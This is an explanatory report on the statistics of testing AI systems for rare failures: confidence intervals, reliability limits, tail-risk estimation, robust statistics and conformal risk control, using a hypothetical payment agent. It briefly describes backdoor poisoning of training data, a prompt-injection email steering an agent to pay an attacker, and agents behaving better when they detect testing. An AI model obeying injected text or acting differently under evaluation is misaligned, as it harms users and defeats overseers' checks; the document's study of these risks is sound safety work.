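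### Error bars in AI testing

These are old ideas in statistics, but AI developers were slow to use them. In 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, described a "highest number is best" mentality, with developers reporting scores without a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a system gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

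Miller then adjusts the formula for related questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic's models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had about 1,000 independent questions. Miller also estimates that, under plausible assumptions, it takes nearly 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Comparing rates of rare harms takes more prompts. Kaur calculates that it would take about 3,700 per model to have the same chance of detecting a drop in a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

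Miller's intervals depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of independent results follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well such intervals work when there are few results. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100, and checked how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

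That figure is an average over every possible accuracy, and the method does much worse for systems that rarely fail. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without a failure, and whenever it does, the formula gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero. The interval therefore misses the true rate more than a third of the time. The formula also gives zero, plus or minus zero, for the payment agent after 3,000 clean tests. A developer who calculates error bars this way will report no uncertainty whenever the tests find no failures.

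Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that handles extreme scores better, or a Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian calculation starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the test results. After 3,000 clean tests, its 95% upper limit is again about 0.001. It also gives a probability of only about one half that the agent will pass another 3,000 tests, which is the number of tasks it does in just over four minutes. A company with other reasons to trust the agent could start from a more favourable assumption, but its confidence would then come partly from those reasons, not only from the tests.

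Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took the Bayesian approach further in *HiBayES*. They were concerned with tests of agents, in which one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run and evaluators may have fewer than 20 results. Their statistical model estimates all the groups of tasks together, so that results in one group inform the estimate for another. In one example, an AI model correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance halfway between the two groups, at about 65%, with an interval wide enough to reflect how different the groups are.

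The payments company could use this method to help estimate how the agent handles an unusual forgery, tested only ten times, from hundreds of tests of common ones. The estimate will be better if the agent detects both kinds in similar ways. If the unusual forgery exploits a weakness that the common ones don't, good results on the common ones may make the agent look safer than it is.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which gives guidance on the same kind of statistical model and illustrates it with 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It distinguishes between how well a system does on a fixed set of questions and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two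 AI models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. The payments company needs the second kind of estimate because the invoices it will receive are not the ones in the test.

Better methods have not become normal practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (September 2026) presents software for calculating such intervals. It describes current practice as either giving no measure of uncertainty or running statistics directly on an AI judge's scores, as if the judge made no mistakes.

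Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier systems. Only one of the results in them included exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none included information about how the trials were related. The review was preliminary and included the card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the newest cards.

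Anthropic reported in the Claude 2 model card that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, from which Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

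### Why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began to trust computers with functions that lives depend on. They usually count failures per hour. A program that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour has probability e^(−λt) of running for t hours without a failure. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, which is the rule of three again. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

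In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. One of the two workarounds they considered was to use reliability growth models, which track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and extend the trend into the future. They found that these models still required excessive testing.

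The other idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one fails, another can still work. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. Engineers could show that by testing each for 300,000 hours, which takes 100 computers about four months. If the versions fail independently, they will both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But the versions may share a weakness, like the payment agent and its checker. To show that both fail together no more than once in a billion hours, the engineers would have to run them together for three billion hours, which is the test they were trying to avoid.

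Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Engineers might well build a program that was reliable enough and still have no way to demonstrate it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later described the reliability levels that anyone could claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

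AI developers can run many copies of an agent at once on simulated tasks, an advantage over engineers who must test in real time. At an invented price of one cent per task, three billion tests of the payment agent would cost $30 million, which a large company might pay to rule out a failure that would bankrupt it. The company would still need three billion invoices that resemble the ones the agent will handle in use. If it generates them from a few thousand templates, the effective sample size may be closer to the number of templates. And if the agent can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently, even three billion varied invoices won't rule out the failure in real use.

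### Driverless cars

The same problem arises in testing driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

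Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. It criticises this and similar estimates from the car industry for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the rates of death and injury by test-driving the cars before release.

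Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, has since collected its miles by carrying passengers, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

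The analysis does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the death rate RAND used, there would be about three deaths on average in 271 million miles, with a 5% chance of none. Waymo's roughly three crashes with a serious injury or a death may have included several fatal ones or none. The total is therefore compatible with a death rate well below the human one or close to it. Even this comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

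A count of zero can be weak evidence of safety when few failures were expected. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, and the chance of having none at that rate is well below one in 10,000. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven much less, they would have had about two, and the chance of having none is about 15%.

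The analysis also combines many versions of Waymo's software, since splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group. Waymo points out that most of the miles are recent. But if an update introduced a rare fault, the miles driven on earlier versions would hide it for some time.

To estimate its effect on deaths, Waymo also relies on simulated crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations suggest that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause, but they can't include the kinds of fatal crashes that only a driverless car would have.

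## Can rare failures be estimated before they happen?

After 3,000 clean tests, the payments company still can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, partly because it has recorded only a pass or a fail for each test. A language model's probabilities provide more information. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same agent may pay an invoice on one run and reject it on the next. Researchers who can read the probabilities can multiply those of an answer's tokens to find how likely the model was to give that answer, even if it never has.

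Such information helps estimate tail risk, the risk from events too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Some researchers extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a test, and some make failures artificially common. Others try to calculate the probability of a failure from the network's parameters.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Engineers who build flood defences may need to plan for a once-in-a-century flood using only a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many independent draws (suitably rescaled) follows one of just three families of curves. Engineers can therefore extrapolate from the highest floods on record without knowing much about ordinary water levels.

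Jones, Tong and colleagues applied the theory to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. A single test of a query will almost always miss the behaviour whether this probability is one in 10,000 or one in a billion, although the behaviour is 100,000 times as likely in the first case.

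Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three families. If so, the score that only one query in n exceeds lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = α + β ln n.

The method estimates α and β from the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to the number of queries expected in use.

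Suppose the payments company tests 1,000 forged invoices and estimates the probability that the agent will pay each one. One forgery in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of forgeries rises tenfold. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The company should expect the worst of 100,000 forgeries to succeed about 1.7% of the time, or 170 times as often as the worst one it tested.

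To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most capable models of 2024.

On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 did better, with 86% of them within a factor of ten. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared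 with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because a developer who relies on one may release an unsafe model.

The chance of a harmful answer can also be high across many queries even when it is low for each one. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 queries from a test of 1,000, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. They had to reuse queries to make up the larger sets.

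Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate in one pass through the network. A real model could reveal the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was only a factor of 1.5. This was probably an easier task, since 100 samples can't measure probabilities much below 1%.

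Nobody has proved that elicitation probabilities must follow the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decrease regularly with longer training, and their plotted lines are often roughly straight. They tested the pattern over at most three orders of magnitude. A company that handles billions of queries a day would have to extend the line much further and could not check the result.

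### Making failures common

Importance sampling is an older technique that statisticians also use in finance and manufacturing. Suppose the agent, given one particular invoice, pays it wrongly on one run in a million. In 10,000 runs the company can expect 0.01 failures, so it will almost certainly see none. If its engineers alter the agent so that every wrong answer is 10,000 times as likely, the agent will fail on 1% of runs, or about 100 times in 10,000 runs.

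Each of these failures gets a weight of 10⁻⁴, because the original agent was 10,000 times less likely to produce it. A hundred failures with this weight add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives one in a million, the correct rate. A count of about 100 has a standard error of about 10, so the estimate is accurate to roughly 10%. The company would need 100 million runs of the original agent to get the same accuracy.

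In practice, altering a model makes some wrong answers more likely by a larger factor than others, so each needs its own weight. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the altered model gives it with probability q(y), the weight is

w(y) = p(y) / q(y).

The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs. It is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every wrong answer that the original can.

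An estimate that is right on average can still be far too low in a single experiment. Suppose the agent can fail on this invoice in two ways. It skips the approval check on one run in 10 million, and it misreads the amount on nine runs in 10 million. The engineers think only of the approval check, so their altered agent skips it on 1% of runs but misreads the amount on just one run in a billion. In 10,000 runs they will see about 100 skipped checks, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and probably no misread amounts. They will conclude that the agent fails on one run in 10 million, which is a tenth of the true rate.

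The altered agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of misreading the amount during those runs. That failure would have a weight of 900 and would raise the estimated failure rate to 9%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimate is exactly right, but the engineers will almost always get a figure that is ten times too low. The 100 weights they see are all equal, which would normally indicate a precise estimate.

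*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Statisticians usually check an importance-sampling estimate by measuring how much its weights vary, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the weights of observed failures can't show whether the altered model under-samples other failures. The check is least reliable when coverage is worst, because the under-sampled failures are the least likely to be observed.

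### Importance sampling on language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five openly available models, the largest of which, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. They first asked each model the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. When it drew tokens at random and the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

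Angell and colleagues used activation steering to change the network's internal numbers so that it refused less often and harmful answers became common. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever produce those answers. The researchers therefore used the original model to generate some of the tokens, and searched for the combination of settings that should give the steadiest estimates. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

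The researchers also found that small changes of wording can greatly change the estimated risk. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at five in a trillion. When the question used the word "belittle" instead, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody can check the lower figure by direct sampling, and under-coverage could have made it far too low. The higher figure is easier to confirm, and the researchers did find harmful answers quickly when they sampled from the rewordings with the highest estimates.

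A company that has measured the risk of one forged invoice very accurately may know little about the risk of the next. Angell and colleagues addressed this by combining importance sampling with extreme value theory. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, estimated the risk for 30% of these queries, and used the estimates to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, although both groups contained rewordings of the same questions.

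Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, with a probability of one in a billion, but on smaller models: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. They train the model towards the failure, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Because the failure is too rare to learn from directly, they train on a substitute signal. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete a database, the signal could be any attempt to delete something. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, and one that omits a route to the failure leaves that route under-sampled.

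Most of their test events were simple, such as a particular rare word appearing in the model's answer. They chose these because they could find the true probability another way. At every step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that the rare word will come next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, and averaging over many runs, gives an accurate answer even if the word never appears. Finding the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by counting occurrences would take about 100 billion runs.

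For events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for training. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. Researchers could check these estimates because they could already find the true probabilities by other means. They have no similar way to check an estimate of the probability that an agent will delete a database.

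Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure without altering the model. They start many answers at once, give each an equal share of the total probability as its weight, and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they use the network's internal state to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. They copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Their estimate is the sum of the weights of the answers that end in the failure.

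This estimate is right on average however the researchers choose the groups. A bad choice makes the method less efficient, because it may then make few copies of the answers that are heading for the failure, and most runs will miss it. One advantage over importance sampling is that the researchers can change their definition of the failure afterwards and reuse the same answers, because those answers don't come from a model altered to produce the failure as first defined.

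### Reading the probability from the network

Importance sampling needs examples of the failure, and some failures are nearly impossible to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. No known computer could find an input that produces a chosen string, so a method that relied on finding one would put the probability of that string at zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ without any search.

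Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to make similar estimates for neural networks. In 2024 they compared four methods of estimating how often a small language model, given random inputs such as strings of Spanish tokens, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but limited each method to 65,536 runs.

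Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One made each input token more likely the more it raised the target's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could also find combinations of tokens that raised the score together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the network's internal numbers. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the network's internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so that n runs yielded n² artificial states, and counted how many would produce the target. With 65,536 runs, there could be more than four billion states. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition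 than being uncorrelated.

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The random walk did best on the larger models, and the simpler form did best on the smaller ones. Before scoring the methods, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the estimates were zero.

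Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody using these methods in practice would know the true probabilities, so they repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave exactly zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. A company that mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer QLD, despite the 2024 ranking. Parulekar and Liu's own method also works with internal states and was less biased than QLD, but it assumes that the distribution of those states has a particular shape. On some inputs that assumption was wrong, and the estimates were far too low.

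In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took on a more general goal, to do at least as well as random sampling by analysing how a network works. *Competing with sampling* presents this idea as a conjecture called the "matching sampling principle". An algorithm given an explanation of a network's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as people can by running the network on random inputs. The explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, provided that the algorithm can use it.

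In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated a simple neural network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. The network was a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, one of the most basic kinds. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a table of parameters and applies a fixed function to every number in the result. The researchers set the parameters at random, as engineers do before training begins.

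Their algorithm uses cumulants to follow the distribution of the network's internal numbers from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. This departure is small in a wide random network, so the algorithm needs only the first few cumulants. For a network with n values in each layer and a target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, and the experiments used other functions.

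At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. The algorithm's advantage was especially large for rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

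A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 parameters, while Phi-4 has 14 billion. The more serious limitation is that these networks are untrained. Training gives the parameters a structure that the algorithm does not take into account, and Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will require a record of how the training went. The method also needs a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs, which a company does not have for its invoices.

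*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction; the work has yet to be extended to trained networks. ARC's eventual plan, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the network to lower that estimate, even if nobody has seen it fail. Such an estimate could give developers a way to reduce failures they can't find, though it would not prove that the network is safe. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director describes the agenda as "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

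### Failures of an unfamiliar kind

Extreme-value forecasts assume that the worst cases in use will follow the same pattern as the worst cases in the test. Suppose that, unknown to the company, the agent skips every check when it sees one supplier's name, which appears on one forged invoice in 50,000. A test of 1,000 forgeries has only a 2% chance of including that name. Without it, the ten highest scores come from forgeries that fool the agent in ordinary ways, and a line through them gives the wrong forecast.

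Importance sampling could find the supplier's name if the altered distribution of invoices made it common enough. The engineers would have to include the name by luck or use a search that could discover it. The method depends on the new distribution covering every major cause of failure, which the engineers can't confirm from the failures they have found.

A structural method would not need to come across the name, because whatever makes the agent respond to it is in the parameters. But the method has to simplify, whether by treating two parts of the internal state as independent or by ignoring the higher cumulants, and it assumes that what it leaves out has little effect on the probability of failure. That assumption is reasonable for random parameters. If training has taught the agent to react to one particular name, the parameters responsible are not random, and an algorithm that treats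 them as random could miss the failure completely.

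## Which statistical guarantees survive bad data and changed conditions?

The estimates described so far depend on correct records and on future invoices that resemble the tested ones. Robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, deals with incorrect records. Statisticians assume that a small share of the data is wrong, perhaps because somebody planted false records, and look for estimates that these errors barely change.

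Suppose the payments company collects 100 reports of the agent's losses, in thousands of dollars. Ninety-five correctly give a loss of 0.1, but somebody has changed the other five from 0.1 to 10. The mean is (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 10)/100 = 0.595, about six times the true figure. The median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 0.1.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. A single extreme value can move the mean that far, so the mean's breakdown point is essentially zero. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible, because once most of the data is corrupt, nobody can tell which part to believe.

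When some of the data has been corrupted, collecting more can't remove all of the error. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers an adversary who inspects the sample and replaces a share ε of it. Even if the true data follow a bell curve, no method can guarantee an error much smaller than ε standard deviations when estimating the mean, however large the sample.

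Records with many measurements are harder to protect. If the company takes the median of each measurement separately, each median may be off by about ε standard deviations, and over d measurements these errors can combine to about ε√d. With 5% corruption and 10,000 measurements, that is about five standard deviations. An older method, the Tukey median, avoids this growth but is impractical to compute. In 2016 two groups of researchers found the first fast methods that tolerate more than a negligible share of bad records when there are many measurements. The error of one group's methods depends on the share of corrupted data, not on the number of measurements. Each planted record may look normal, but if the planted records together shift the mean, they also spread the data out in the direction of the shift. One of the methods finds a direction with too much spread, removes the records most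 responsible, and repeats.

A guarantee against a small share of bad data may not be enough for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included malicious documents. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, was nearly the same at every model size. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of malicious documents needed to attack it was about 43 times smaller.

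### When the outlier is the disaster

If the five reports of 10 are genuine, the mean of 0.595 is correct, and the median leaves out 84% of the total loss, which may be the part that matters most for safety work.

The agent described earlier loses $100 million on one task in a billion, and its loss record otherwise matches that of an agent that never loses anything. If even one record in a billion might be false, no statistical method can reliably distinguish the two agents from their records alone. Diakonikolas and Kane note that, in general, two distributions can have very different means even if they differ only in a small share of extreme cases. Robust methods get around this by assuming that extreme values are limited in some way, for instance that the variance is below a known figure, but a safety analyst often has no grounds for that assumption.

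NASA had satellite measurements of very low ozone over Antarctica before the ozone hole became public in 1985. Its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the amount of ozone, as possible errors. In July 1984 the NASA team noticed a sudden increase in flags in the data for October 1983 and compared the readings with measurements from the ground. In the popular version, NASA missed the hole because the software had thrown the low readings away as errors. RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists, calls that version "mostly true, but not quite".

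The payments company could likewise use the median to track routine losses, but it should investigate every outlier before discarding it.

### Setting a caution threshold

Some guarantees require almost no knowledge of how the data behave. Suppose a fraud detector gives each invoice a suspicion score. The agent pays invoices that score below a threshold and passes the rest to a person, so lowering the threshold makes it more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name for choosing the threshold.

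The company first runs the agent on n calibration cases, which are invoices for which it knows the right decision. It then chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n/(n+1))·R + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R is the average loss over the n calibration cases at that setting, B is the largest loss that any one case can cause, and α is the target, the highest expected loss the company will accept. If the company counts 1 for an unauthorised payment and 0 for anything else, B is 1 and the expected loss is simply the failure rate.

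With 999 calibration cases and k failures among them, the left side is (k + 1)/1,000, so a target of 1% allows at most nine failures. Even with no failures, the left side is 0.1%, so the company can't certify any target below that. If it sets a lower target, the procedure falls back on the most cautious setting, which requires a person's approval for every payment.

The formula amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and averaging over all n + 1 cases. If the next real invoice is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss cannot exceed that average. The argument requires no model of the invoices, the agent or the fraud detector. The guarantee still holds if the detector is poor, but the agent then has to pass far more invoices to a person.

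The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With a 1% target, an agent that does a million tasks a day could still make 10,000 unauthorised payments daily. To certify a target of one in a billion, the company would need at least 999,999,999 calibration cases. The 1% is also an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. If the company allows nine failures in 999 cases, there is a 46% chance that the threshold it chooses has a true failure rate above 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, it could allow only four failures.

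Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that more caution never increases the loss in any individual case. But if a lower threshold sends reviewers so many invoices that they start approving forgeries without reading them, more caution could increase the loss, and the original method could miss its target by almost any amount. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues later proved guarantees for bounded losses that can rise or fall as caution increases.

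### Exchangeability and the new customer

The most important assumption is exchangeability. Write Z₁, …, Zₙ for the calibration cases and Zₙ₊₁ for the next real one, each consisting of an invoice and the right decision about it. The cases are exchangeable if, for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n + 1, the lists

(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n+1))

have the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition, and the company doesn't need to know what the distribution is.

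Suppose the company calibrates the agent on invoices from shops and then signs up its first building firms. Building firms pay many subcontractors, who often change their bank details, so a request to pay a new account is much less suspicious. An invoice from a building firm could appear only last in the list, never among the calibration cases, so the cases are no longer exchangeable.

If the agent makes unauthorised payments on 1% of invoices from shops and 20% of those from building firms, and a tenth of all invoices come from building firms, the overall rate is 2.9%. That is 29,000 unauthorised payments a day instead of 10,000, and the company could not have predicted the increase from the calibration data. Exchangeability also fails if the agent recognises calibration cases and behaves better on them.

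### What happened when researchers tried it

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models. The 2025 paper *Taming Variability*, for example, describes a calibrated gate that controls whether a model's answer is sent, withheld, regenerated or escalated.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case much like the payment agent, in which hidden text in an email directs the agent to pay an invoice into an attacker's account. A payment instruction has fields such as the amount, the account and a message. An outsider may reasonably influence the message but should never determine the account.

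If the company controls only the average failure rate over all fields, failures can concentrate in the dangerous ones. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, destination fields, which determine where something goes, made up about 12% of the total, so an overall limit of 1% could allow failures in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a system with an overall limit of 10% had a failure rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

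Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit for destination fields, the failure rate was between 0% and 0.3% across six models. Passwords and other credentials were too rare to have their own threshold. No calibration set had more than 22, and the lowest limit the method could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They had to group credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covered only the group as a whole.

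The protection also disrupted legitimate work. With a fraud signal that a real company could compute, the system blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. When it rejected every flagged action, it completed 9.9% of tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that some of this cost is unavoidable. Kotte limits the error among the answers a system gives, rather than among all the cases it receives. Let μ be its error rate when it answers everything, and p the share it answers after calibration. The answered cases contribute at most αp to the error, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives the smallest share that the system must withhold:

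1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% on a test of finding names in text. To bring that down to 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even with a perfect way to identify the wrong ones. On a hard set of factual questions, smaller models had an average error rate of 80%, and to reach 10% they would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target of 20% or less. The best method certified 80 of them.

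Kotte then calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Updating the threshold after each answer did not help in these transfers at any of the seven speeds tried. It did help when conditions changed gradually, and in one test of change over time it reduced the rate of violations from 60% to 4%.

### Repairs and their price

If the company knows how the mix of invoices will change, it can reweight the calibration cases. Suppose that building firms supplied 10% of its 999 calibration cases but will supply half of future invoices. Each building-firm case should then count five times, and each of the others about 0.56 times. In general the weight is

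w(x) = (probability of invoice x in future use) / (probability of x in calibration).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this repair for conformal methods, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to risk control. For a new invoice x, the condition becomes

[Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ + w(x)B] / [Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α,

where Xᵢ is the i-th calibration invoice, Lᵢ is the loss on it, and the sums run over all n.

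The repair reduces the effective sample size, because a few cases now carry much of the weight. A common estimate of that size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 360 here instead of 999. For an invoice from a building firm, the lowest target that the company can certify rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. According to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), the results also vary more from one calibration sample to the next, which makes them less reliable.

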